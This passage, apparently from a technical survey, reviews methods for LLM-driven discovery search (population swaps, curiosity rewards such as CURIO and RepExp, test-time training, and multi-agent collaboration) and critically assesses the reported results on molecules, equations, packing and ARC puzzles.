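Every five rounds, the search picks random pairs, one candidate from each population, and may swap them. Let $h_1$ be the cold candidate's score and $h_2$ the hot one's, this time with lower scores being better. The probability of a swap is

$$A=\min\left\{1,\;e^{-\xi(\beta_1-\beta_2)(h_2-h_1)}\right\}.$$

The swap always happens if the hot candidate is better, and otherwise becomes less likely as the gap grows. The search adjusts $\xi$ as it runs so that it accepts roughly 30% to 40% of proposed swaps.

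For molecules, $h=\log(1-s)$, where $s$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta_1-\beta_2=0.6$ and the starting value $\xi=2.5$, the exponential becomes

$$\left(\frac{1-s_1}{1-s_2}\right)^{1.5}.$$

If the cold molecule scores 0.6 and the hot one 0.5, the chance of a swap is $(0.4/0.5)^{1.5}$, or 72%. The last column of the table shows the effect of a larger $\xi$, because $\xi$ rose during the experiments.

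| Cold score | Hot score | Chance of a swap, $\xi=2.5$ | Chance of a swap, $\xi=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 72% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% |

The formula comes from treating the two populations as samples from distributions proportional to $e^{-\xi\beta_1h}$ and $e^{-\xi\beta_2h}$. The exponential is then the probability of the pair after the swap divided by its probability before, and accepting swaps at this rate leaves both distributions unchanged. Strong candidates could take over the hot population under ordinary migration, but they should not under this rule. The argument is only approximate, because nobody knows the distribution of candidates in a search run by a language model.

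### EvoDiverse on molecules and equations

Wang and colleagues first searched for molecules that inhibit two enzymes, JNK3 and GSK3β. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the molecules, and a trained predictor scored up to 10,000 of them in each search. The table gives the average score of the ten best molecules, excluding any too similar to those already chosen.

| Search | JNK3 | GSK3β |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one population | 0.66 | 0.82 |
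| Two isolated populations | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| One hotter population | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| EvoDiverse | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On JNK3, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 sufficiently different molecules, compared with about 50 for the standard search, and its best molecules scored higher. On GSK3β, its final score was no higher than the standard search's, even though EvoDiverse made 8,673 model calls and the standard search stopped early after 3,220. With three runs per method, EvoDiverse had no statistically significant lead over two isolated populations on either enzyme. The single hotter population did worst on both, so weaker selection hurt results without a colder population to refine the molecules it found.

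In the default version, the hot population's prompt also asked for unusual molecules. This request was unnecessary, since the score on GSK3β rose to 0.89 and the score on JNK3 stayed about the same when both populations used the cold prompt.

In the second trial, models had to recover equations from data, with 1,000 programs per search. The table shows the share of problems for which a search found an equation that predicted the test data to within 10%, averaged over DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.

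| Field | One hotter population | Two isolated populations | EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 30.1% | 28.3% | 40.8% |
| Biology | 10.4% | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| Chemistry | 50.6% | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Materials science | 69.4% | 69.9% | 80.3% |

These are the clearest gains in quality, and Wang and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. But the comparison did not include a single population with ordinary selection, so it does not show whether two populations are better than that. Diversity was 4% to 13% higher than with the better alternative, but the measure was embedding distance, which can reflect differences in code rather than in approach.

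### How migration made two islands alike

The task in the third trial was to write a program that places 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps and maximizes the sum of their radii. Each search evaluated 1,000 programs. The island search moved programs between its two populations every five rounds.

| Search | Best sum | Average of the top 100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one population | 2.4986 | 2.4302 | 0.61 |
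| Two islands with frequent migration | 2.4247 | 2.4241 | 0.48 |
| Two isolated populations | 2.4105 | 2.3330 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.5461 | 2.5138 | 0.78 |

Frequent migration produced the lowest diversity of the four. The two islands became nearly identical, and each supplied half of the top 100 programs. The average of those programs was only 0.0006 below the best, which is consistent with most of them being variants of a single solution. With isolation, one of the two populations contributed nothing to the top 100, so half the budget was wasted. In EvoDiverse, the cold population supplied 68% of the top programs, and the hot population, which remained more varied, supplied 32%.

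Accepting every proposed swap gave a best sum of 2.4507, which suggests the swap rule matters here. On the physics equations, the rule raised the share of solved problems from 34.6% to 41.6%. For molecules that inhibit GSK3β, accepting every swap worked just as well as the rule.

The circle results are weaker evidence about selection pressure than the names "hot" and "cold" suggest. In the cold population, with the settings Wang and colleagues list, a program as good as EvoDiverse's best was only about 5% more likely to become a parent than one as good as the islands' best. In the hot population, it was 1% more likely. The two populations also sampled from the language model at different temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0, which may have mattered more. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for this task, so luck could also account for some of the differences. All four searches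 fell well short of 2.635, the reference value used to scale the scores.

Swaps need no extra evaluations, but the two populations have to share one budget, and the user has to choose the gap between them and how often they exchange candidates. The method is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Errors in the equation task ranged from about 10 to a hundred-millionth, so Wang and colleagues used the logarithm of the error in the swap rule. With the raw error, the search solved one of 24 biology problems instead of six.

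## Trials of curiosity rewards

Varied prompts, islands and hot populations help preserve diversity, but the search still rewards only high scores. A curiosity bonus also rewards unfamiliarity. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to act for a long time before it scores its first point and needs another signal to learn from in the meantime.

### Prediction error, counts and surprise

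Pathak and colleagues introduced the best-known version of the curiosity reward in 2017, for agents that play video games. A small network learns to predict the next situation from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent's bonus is the size of the prediction error. The error shrinks in places the agent visits often, so the bonus fades there.

This scheme fails when outcomes are random. If an action flips a coin, the agent can never learn to predict the result, so it can keep collecting the bonus by flipping. In *random network distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues avoid much of the problem by changing what the network predicts. A second network with fixed, random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers, and the predictor learns to reproduce that list. The correct list does not depend on chance, so a large error mostly means that the predictor has seen few similar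 situations.

Suppose an agent has already flipped the same coin a thousand times. Four kinds of bonus treat the next flip differently:

- A bonus for rarely visited situations, such as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, has dropped to about 0.03.
- The prediction error is as large as it was for the first flip.
- *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how much an observation changes beliefs, is close to zero, because one more flip hardly alters the estimate of the coin's bias.
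- An entropy bonus does not depend on the coin. It rewards the agent for keeping its own choices random, whether or not they lead anywhere new.

Counting visits works for small games, but almost every long text is new, so nearly every count would be one. A method for language models needs a way to recognize similar texts.

### Picking dissimilar candidates to check

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's own *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each token. Their method, RepExp, averages the last layer's hidden states over an answer to get one vector $h$. If the search has already chosen answers with vectors $h_1,\ldots,h_m$, the bonus for another answer is

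$$h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^m h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a small constant. Take vectors of two numbers with $\lambda=1$, and suppose that rules about small numbers have the vector (1, 0) and rules about position have (0, 1). After the search chooses one rule about small numbers, another gets a bonus of 1/2 and a rule about position gets 1. After ten rules about small numbers, the next one gets only 1/11, while the position rule still gets 1. The bonus is related to prediction error, because it limits how wrong a linear model fitted to the chosen answers could be about the new one. It requires no extra network.

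RepExp generates a large pool of answers. It picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the answer with the highest bonus until it has $k$ answers, and sends only those to the verifier. With Qwen2.5-14B, this improved verifier efficiency by over 50% on four of five sets of mathematics, programming and puzzle tasks.

The method does not reduce the amount of generation, because the whole pool must be generated before selection starts. Tuyls and colleagues see it as directly useful in domains where checking is expensive, such as those that need expert judgments.

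They also used the bonus as an extra reward in training. On AIME 2024, 80 samples from the resulting model gave the same coverage as 256 from a model trained with GRPO, and coverage at large $k$ no longer fell below the untrained model's. This is a better result than the diversity rewards in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* achieved, but that study counted approaches instead of measuring coverage.

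### Steering away from familiar continuations

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies curiosity while the model generates text. Its method, Exploratory Sampling, adds a small network, the *distiller*, which learns to predict the output of the model's last layer from the output of its first. The distiller trains on a whole batch of answers as the model generates them, so what it learns from one answer affects the others.

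At each step, the distiller's prediction implies a probability $q$ for every possible next token. If the model's own probability is $p$, the method samples with probability proportional to

$$\frac{p^{\,1+\beta}}{q^{\,\beta}},\qquad \beta=0.25.$$

Suppose the model has written "Remove the" and gives "third" a probability of 20% and "smallest" 80%. After many programs about small numbers, the distiller predicts 5% and 95%. The formula then raises the probability of "third" to 27%. If the distiller had matched the model's probabilities exactly, the formula would have left them unchanged, so even a perfectly predictable idea is not penalized.

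The table shows coverage for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and method | 8 samples | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, ordinary sampling | 61.2% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2024, Exploratory Sampling | 61.8% | 68.5% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, ordinary sampling | 51.4% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| AIME 2025, Exploratory Sampling | 46.2% | 53.6% | 61.3% | 67.8% |

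The gains at 64 samples are about three problems on each benchmark, and with eight samples the method did worse on AIME 2025. Another table in the paper gives 63.9% instead of 67.8% for the last entry, which would nearly halve that gain. The method slowed generation by less than 5%. Combining it with majority voting helped only slightly, and only at larger budgets, as expected when the extra correct answers are rare.

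To check that the distiller's errors carry information, Zeng and colleagues replaced them with random noise of the same size. Coverage at 64 samples fell back to 70.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.0% on AIME 2025, close to ordinary sampling. This is a good control, but it doesn't rule out an effect of temperature. If the distiller knew nothing and gave every token the same probability, the formula would reduce to $p^{1.25}$, which is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.8. Some of the benefit could therefore come from a lower effective temperature, which random noise would not reproduce. A lower temperature could also explain why GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate on programming problems rose from 43.4% to 51.8%, since variety between attempts cannot raise the average success rate.

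### Training on the test problem

In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model's weights change while it works on a problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) groups these methods by the source of their reward. Some methods reward answers that agree with the majority, which pushes the model further towards its most common answer. Others run each candidate answer through an evaluator.

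*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called TTT-Discover to open problems in science and engineering. In each of 50 steps, the method selects eight earlier solutions, has the model write 64 new candidates from each, scores all 512 with an evaluator and updates the model once. The selection favours solutions that have led to high scores and adds a bonus for those rarely used, so TTT-Discover already includes a form of count-based exploration.

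Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong goal when only the best candidate matters. Suppose one version of a model always writes programs that score 0.9. Another writes programs that score 0.5, except for one in a hundred, which scores 1. The first has the higher average, but in 512 attempts the second has a 99.4% chance of finding a program that scores 1. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

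$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward. With $\beta=10$, the first version still does better, at 9.0 against 5.9. With $\beta=50$, the second leads by 45.4 to 45.0. A large $\beta$ throughout would make early training unstable, so the method adjusts it for each starting solution.

TTT-Discover set records on several tasks using the open model gpt-oss-120b and about $500 of computation per problem. On one GPU programming task, its code ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The paper also compares it with Best-of-25,600, which uses the same number of samples without training the model.

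*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that performance on code-generation tasks with frequent, graded feedback peaked after one or two steps of test-time training and then declined. Those runs used plain GRPO and only 320 candidates in total, so they do not directly test TTT-Discover.

### How CURIO adds curiosity

Exponential weighting favours rare successes, but it also directs training towards the programs that currently score best, so a weak program with a promising idea gets little weight. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover to counter this.

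The bonus comes from a predictor that works on the model's hidden states. Let $s_t$ be the hidden state just before the model writes token $t$, and $a_t$ the vector that represents the token. A small network $\phi$, the encoder, turns each hidden state into another list of numbers of the same length, and the predictor $f$ guesses the encoded version of the state that follows. Its error is

$$e_t=\tfrac12\big\|\phi(s_{t+1})-f(\phi(s_t),a_t)\big\|.$$

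In each of the 50 rounds, or *epochs*, CURIO proceeds as follows:

1. It generates and scores programs as TTT-Discover does. It then drops any group of 64 whose programs all got the same reward.
2. It records the prediction error at every token the model sampled, and trains the encoder and predictor as it goes.
3. It standardizes the errors by subtracting their average over the epoch and dividing by their standard deviation.
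4. It keeps the result as a bonus $b_t$ only where the model wrote something other than its most likely token. Everywhere else, the bonus is zero.
5. It adds the bonus to the task signal and updates the model.

The task signal for program $i$ compares it with the other programs in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R_j}\text{ over the others}}-1.$$

Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the model close to its original version, each token's update is proportional to $A_i+\eta\, b_t$. A positive total makes the token more likely in the same context, and a negative total makes it less likely. The weight $\eta$ declines over the run. At epoch $\tau$, counted from zero, it is

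$$\eta=\eta_0\max\Big(0.1,\;\tfrac12\big[1+\cos(\pi\tau/50)\big]\Big).$$

Here is one token's update with made-up numbers. After "Remove the", the most likely word is "smallest", but the model samples "third" and then botches the code. The program scores poorly. Its $e^{\beta R}$ is 1, while the others average 2, so $A=1/2-1=-0.5$. The prediction error at "third" is 3.2, the epoch's average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, which gives $b=1.5$. With $\eta_0=0.5$, the result depends on when this happens:

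| Epoch | Weight $\eta$ | Curiosity term | Total for "third" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 25 | 0.25 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| 40 or later | 0.05 | +0.075 | −0.425 |

At the start of the run, the update makes "third" more likely even though the program failed. By the middle, the bad score outweighs the curiosity bonus. If the model had written "smallest" in an equally poor program, the total would have been −0.5 throughout. The bonus can also be negative, so an unusual token with an error of only 1.2 would get $b=-1$ and a total of −1.0 at epoch 0.

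In step 1, CURIO drops the group if all 64 programs from a starting solution fail, so the curiosity bonus cannot guide a search that has not yet received any reward.

### Results on mathematics and cell data

Feng and colleagues tested CURIO on six mathematical tasks. Four of them, Erdős's minimum-overlap problem and three autocorrelation inequalities, require finding a step function that gives the best value in a known inequality. The fifth is the 26-circle packing problem also used to test EvoDiverse. In the sixth, HadamardMatrix, the program must fill a 29-by-29 matrix with 1s and −1s to make its determinant as large as possible.

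They also tested it on single-cell data. Sequencing machines miss many gene transcripts in a cell, and the task is to write a program that estimates each transcript's true level. The search used data from pancreas cells, and the final tests used two other datasets, PBMC (blood cells) and Tabula (lung cells).

Each run had a budget of 25,600 generations. The control was TTT-Discover with the same settings except $\eta_0=0$. The table gives averages over three runs with the smallest and largest of three Qwen3 models.

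| Task | 8B, control | 8B, CURIO | 235B, control | 235B, CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380995 | 0.380932 | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |
| Autocorrelation 1 (lower) | 1.50546 | 1.50513 | 1.50376 | 1.50315 |
| Autocorrelation 2 (higher) | 0.9463 | 0.9481 | 0.9562 | 0.9588 |
| Autocorrelation 3 (lower) | 1.4935 | 1.4846 | 1.4561 | 1.4549 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
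| HadamardMatrix (higher) | 0.5809 | 0.6048 | 0.7846 | 0.9284 |
| Denoising, PBMC (higher) | 0.6842 | 0.7009 | 0.7011 | 0.7156 |
| Denoising, Tabula (higher) | 0.6468 | 0.7165 | 0.7254 | 0.7408 |

Both methods reached the best known value on circle packing, so that task could not show which was better. The largest gain was 18.3%, on HadamardMatrix with the 235B model. With the two smaller models, the gain on that task was about 3% to 4%.

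The 10.8% improvement on Tabula with the 8B model looks large partly because the control did badly. SimpleTES, a search that leaves the model's weights fixed, scored 0.7118 there, and ThetaEvolve, which like CURIO trains at test time, beat CURIO with 0.7207. The choice of model can also matter as much as the curiosity bonus. On Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b had reached 0.380876 without the bonus, slightly better than CURIO's average with the 235B model.

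### Did curiosity cause the gains?

Some part of CURIO probably helps. On the five mathematical tasks where the methods differed, it beat the control in all ten comparisons with the 8B and 235B models. If the bonus had no effect, that would happen about one time in a thousand.

How much the curiosity bonus helps is less certain. Feng and colleagues report averages without the variation between runs, and three runs are few for a search whose result depends on one best program. They also chose the initial weight $\eta_0$ for most tasks by trying 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on the same tasks with the 14B model. Even if the bonus had no effect, the best of three settings would beat a single control three times out of four by chance. This inflates the 14B results most. The largest weight, 0.8, did worse than no bonus on some tasks, so adding the bonus to a new problem without first testing different weights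 could make the results worse.

The evidence that CURIO searched more widely is weak. Feng and colleagues measured how different two programs are by

$$0.1\times\text{difference in length}+10\times\text{difference in lines}+0.5\times\text{characters found in only one}.$$

On Erdős's problem, CURIO's average diversity score ranged from 285 to 411 at different stages of the search, and the control's from 206 to 331. Adding 30 blank lines to a copy of a program would give the pair a score of 303. Two programs with different ideas could score zero if they had the same length, line count and set of characters. Feng and colleagues accept that the score does not establish diversity of ideas, so the trial does not show whether CURIO preserved more approaches.

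Prediction error is also an indirect sign of a new idea. An odd variable name could be hard to predict. Old ideas can also become unpredictable again, because the model's hidden states shift as its weights change. The encoder could remove the signal by giving every hidden state the same code, which would make prediction perfect. Pathak and colleagues guarded against this by also training their encoder to identify the agent's action, but CURIO has no such safeguard.

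A simpler explanation is that any reward for unlikely tokens would have worked. Unlikely tokens probably tend to have above-average errors, so the bonus may act much like an entropy bonus. A control that gave the same bonus to every token except the most likely one would test this.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) try to separate ignorance from randomness. Their method, UG-TTT, trains five small sets of added weights, called *adapters*, on top of one frozen model, and rewards programs on which the adapters disagree. It measures disagreement as the entropy of the adapters' averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. This difference is zero if all adapters give two tokens 50% each, as it should be for a coin flip, and one bit if half the adapters are certain of one token and half of the other.

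They tested it on four of CURIO's tasks with Qwen3-8B and grouped successful programs into families of algorithms, which comes closer to counting distinct approaches. By the last epoch, the programs were as varied as if they were spread evenly across 2.2 to 3.3 families, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for TTT-Discover. The best result improved on three tasks and was slightly worse on Erdős's problem. Without a term that keeps the adapters different, their disagreement almost vanished within two epochs and the circle-packing result fell from 2.6359 to 2.6302. Each result comes from a single run of only 384 candidates, so the gains in quality could be luck.

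### Curiosity about hypotheses

A search for scientific hypotheses can apply a curiosity reward to the results of experiments instead of the wording of programs. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a dataset but no research question. The model proposes a hypothesis, tests it by writing and running an analysis, and uses the result to propose more.

The reward is Bayesian surprise. The system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true and counts $k$ yeses. After the analysis it asks $n$ times again, this time showing the results, and counts $k'$ yeses. The beliefs before and after are

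$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}(1+k+k',\;1+2n-k-k').$$

The surprise is the KL divergence between the model's belief distributions before and after the analysis, and it is rewarded only if the average belief crosses 0.5. Suppose the model is asked $n=10$ times at each stage, and says yes eight times before the analysis and once after it. The average belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the surprise is about 2.4. If the model had said yes nine times after the analysis, the average would have risen to 0.82 and the hypothesis would have received no reward.

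A tree search favours branches that have produced surprises. Over 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, it found 5% to 29% more surprising hypotheses than the other search strategies, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. People with graduate degrees in science or engineering were surprised by about two thirds of the findings they rated. The share was 11% when the search instead rewarded results that the model labelled surprising when prompted directly.

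These ratings do not establish that the findings are true, and a search for surprises favours flukes. If 400 of the 500 hypotheses were false and 5% of their tests wrongly supported them, there would be 20 flukes, and each one whose hypothesis the model had rated unlikely could count as a surprise. Annotators judged 98% of the analyses on one dataset to be faithful to their plans, but a faithful analysis can still produce a fluke. Repeating the surprising tests on fresh data would remove most of the flukes.

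*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses curiosity to choose which data to collect. It is tested in a text-based game where water turns seeds into plants and plants feed animals. One language model writes hypotheses about the rules, and a second uses them to predict what each action will do. A small agent plays the game and collects new observations. The table compares rewards for this agent by how much the hypotheses improved predictions over the whole run. A score of 1 is close to perfect, and 0 means no improvement.

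| How the agent chose its actions | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Reward for change in prediction error | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| The same, averaged over types of event | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Hand-coded to match the test data | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In theory, rewarding a change in prediction error is safer than rewarding the error itself, because the error on pure noise never improves. But in this game the estimates of change were noisy, and the agent spent most of its time on simple movements. Rewarding the error itself had an advantage that it may not have elsewhere, because the game's important events also had longer descriptions and were harder to predict.

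New data did not always lead to new theories. The hypothesis writer's prompt included its previous hypotheses, and the system usually kept a revision only if it improved predictions. The share of accepted revisions fell from about 20% to 2% over a run. With two of the hand-coded agents, the hypotheses from each run formed their own cluster, which Levy and colleagues interpret as a tendency to refine an old theory instead of writing a new one. They warn that the search can easily get stuck this way, because it follows a single set of hypotheses and never starts over. One remedy they suggest is to track several sets at once, similar to the use of islands in evolutionary search.

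## Reports from complete discovery systems

The trial of CURIO included the same search without the curiosity bonus, so its results give some evidence about the effect of the bonus itself. Most reports on complete discovery systems have no such control. A record result shows that some combination of model, prompts, sampling, checks and refinement can work, but not which part was responsible or how often the whole system fails.

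Xing, He and colleagues point out in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) that researchers report only the best of many runs for most evolutionary systems. FunSearch, an early system from Google DeepMind, is an exception, with 4 reported successes in 140 runs. At that rate, a user would need 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and about 100 runs for a 95% chance. Run size also varies widely between systems, from about 150 model calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidates for ThetaEvolve.

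### Two early systems for ARC

In 2024, the ARC puzzles were still hard for language models. Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes a system that worked as follows on each puzzle:

1. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs.
2. The system picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each one produced on the examples, and collected about 3,000 revisions.
3. The programs that reproduced every example voted on which three answers to submit.

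The post gives unusually clear evidence of how much each part of the system helped. The system solved 37% of 100 test puzzles without revision and 50% with it. Each doubling of fresh programs added about 3 percentage points, so 3,000 more would have added only about 2 points. Greenblatt estimates that matching the revision step would have taken 100,000 fresh programs, although this extrapolates far beyond the data. Varying the prompt helped much less. About 5,000 programs from four versions of the prompt did no better than the expected result for 4,096 from the best version.

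Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, repeated the revision step over several generations, with up to 500 programs per puzzle. This scored 53.6% on a public leaderboard where Greenblatt's system had scored 43%. The two systems used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repeated revision. A smaller test isolated it by using 200 calls per puzzle with and without revision. One generation of 200 programs solved 42 of 60 puzzles, and four generations of 50 solved 45. That difference could easily be chance, and revisions also need longer prompts.

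Berman also worried about selection pressure. If 30 programs solve the first two examples of a puzzle and only one other program solves the third, keeping the top ten would discard that program. Berman's system therefore ran a second track that put several parent programs into one prompt, chosen so that at least one of them solved each example. The 60-puzzle test did not cover this track.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and SimpleTES

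FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups called islands. In each round it picks an island, shows the model a program from that island and asks for a variant, which an evaluator then runs and scores. AlphaEvolve scaled up this kind of loop, but Google DeepMind has not released its code or disclosed its budget.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much the evolutionary machinery contributes by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had $20 of model calls per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method showed the model earlier programs that had run without errors, chosen at random regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, so strong selection was not necessary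 for good results. However, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected the comparison.

The definition of the problem mattered more than the search. AlphaEvolve had improved one bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to let programs search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

A better evolutionary search can still be worth the tokens it uses. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), a search called FlashEvolve beat Best-of-N by 0.65 standard deviations over 84 problems in a comparison designed to equalize token use. It beat a version of ShinkaEvolve with default settings by 0.75 standard deviations, so that version performed about as well as Best-of-N, much as Gideoni and colleagues found.

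SimpleTES combines parallel search, refinement and local selection. According to the project's code repository, WILL's *SimpleTES*, each trajectory repeats these steps:

1. Select useful solutions from the trajectory's own history.
2. Show them to the model and generate $K$ new candidates.
3. Score the candidates and add the best one to the history.

With $C$ trajectories of $L$ steps and $K$ candidates per step, a search needs about $C\times L\times K$ evaluations. For example, 4,096 evaluations could cover 32 trajectories of 32 steps with four candidates per step. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains that the selection rule, much like TTT-Discover's, favours solutions with successful descendants and those the search has rarely used. Trajectories do not share histories, so a strong candidate in one cannot take over the others.

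*Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied SimpleTES to 21 problems using open gpt-oss models. SimpleTES more than doubled the speed of LASSO, a widely used statistical algorithm, and found record constructions for Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. These results show that combining sampling, verification and refinement works, but any of the three could be responsible for the gains.

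### Varying breadth and depth

Xing and colleagues tested breadth against depth more directly. Their search makes $n$ variants of the best program so far in each of $T$ generations, so it uses $B=Tn$ model calls. Setting $T=1$ gives Best-of-N, and setting $n=1$ gives a single chain of revisions. They tried many splits of $B$ between $T$ and $n$, with ten runs each, on three geometric tasks. A score of 1 equals the best published result.

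With 128 calls and an 8-billion-parameter model, the best split beat Best-of-N by 0.119 on circle packing and by 0.102 on placing 16 points to minimize the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them. Picking the best split after seeing the results probably inflates these gains a little.

For an average score $V$, Xing and colleagues fitted a formula to the shortfall $1-V$. In equivalent form, it is

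$$1-V=A\,n^{b}\,T^{\,a+c\log n},$$

where $A$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants for each task and model.

When $c$ is negative, substituting $n=B/T$ and setting the derivative to zero gives the best depth:

$$\log T=\tfrac12\log B+\frac{a-b}{2c}.$$

On the distance task with 512 calls, the fitted values imply about 15 generations of 33 programs for the 8B model, and about 56 generations of nine for a 14B model. On the other two tasks, depth worked better almost throughout. Xing and colleagues suspect the difference depends on how often a model proposes the right family of algorithms. If it rarely does, the search needs breadth to find that family before depth can improve it.

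A split that works well on average can still fail on a particular run, because some chains stall at a low score. So Xing and colleagues ran ten chains in parallel and used a bandit rule to decide which to extend. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that no three form a very small triangle, this raised the 8B model's average score to 0.874, compared with 0.678 for a single greedy search and 0.738 for ShinkaEvolve.

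### Agents that share discoveries

Parallel chains do not learn from one another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting them communicate. They gave identical agents the same task, a shared message log and a record of scores, but no roles or manager. Each agent had to start with a different approach. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it then had to keep some variation of its own.

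The table compares each team with the best of the same number of independent agents. The packing rows instead compare the best runs from larger sets of trials.

| Task and model | Team size | Independent | Team | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | – |
| Packing, 3 hours, Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
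| Packing, up to 72 hours, Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Digit classifier size, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 62.4% | 60.7% | – |

On ARC-AGI-3, it took 13 independent agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five. The teams used almost twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the groups of 13 and 33 used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens, respectively, as the teams they matched.

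Two of the 25 games accounted for over four fifths of the five-agent team's successes, so the exact multiples may not carry over to other tasks. On one of these games, the team succeeded 65% of the time, while 64 single agents all failed. Luck cannot explain that gap, because even if a single agent's true success rate were 5%, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 23% of the time.

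In the packing task, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In the three-hour test, 20 teams of three competed with 60 single agents, so both sides had the same total time. In the best run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made it fast, and a third extended it to reward contact with the walls. Park and colleagues compare only the best runs on this task, so teams' typical advantage is unclear.

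The digit classifiers had to reach 99.4% accuracy on a standard set of 10,000 test images. The winning classifier scored 99.41%, one image above the minimum, after the team had checked many versions against the same images. Some of the last bytes it saved may therefore be due to luck, but the 1,203-byte gap between the team and the independent agents is too large for luck to be the main explanation.

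Communication between agents did not always help. Independent agents did better than communicating ones on ARC-AGI-3 until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and also during the first hour of the classifier task. When five agents had to share one agent's budget of game moves, they did worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, the official check runs only after the agents finish, so a team often cannot tell which partial result is worth adopting. That test was small, and it also favored the independent agents by always selecting the better of two finished attempts.

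### When concentration helps

These results suggest that concentrating a search is not always harmful. In the classifier task, all four agents adopted one design within ten minutes of its first success. They then improved different parts of it, so their versions still varied in the details. One agent's 1,993-byte version later fell behind, but combining part of it with the leading design produced the final record.

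Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a task that has $m$ successive stages. If $X_{ij}$ is the time agent $i$ would need for stage $j$, then

$$T_{\text{independent}}=\min_i\sum_j X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_j\min_i X_{ij}.$$

An independent agent has to complete every stage itself, while a team that shares progress moves to the next stage as soon as any member finishes the current one. Suppose there are ten stages, each taking one agent an hour on average, with exponentially distributed times. The fastest of five independent agents then needs about 6.6 hours on average, and a team of five needs 2 hours. If copying reduces the team to two distinct lines of search, it needs 5 hours, which is still faster than the independent agents, but if every member does the same thing, it needs 10 hours, which is slower. Sharing progress has no advantage when there is only one stage.

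The model assumes that a check can confirm each stage. If an approach that cannot lead to a full solution scored highly, it would draw the whole team into a dead end. Park and colleagues' rules also protected variety, so their experiments do not show that unrestricted copying is safe.

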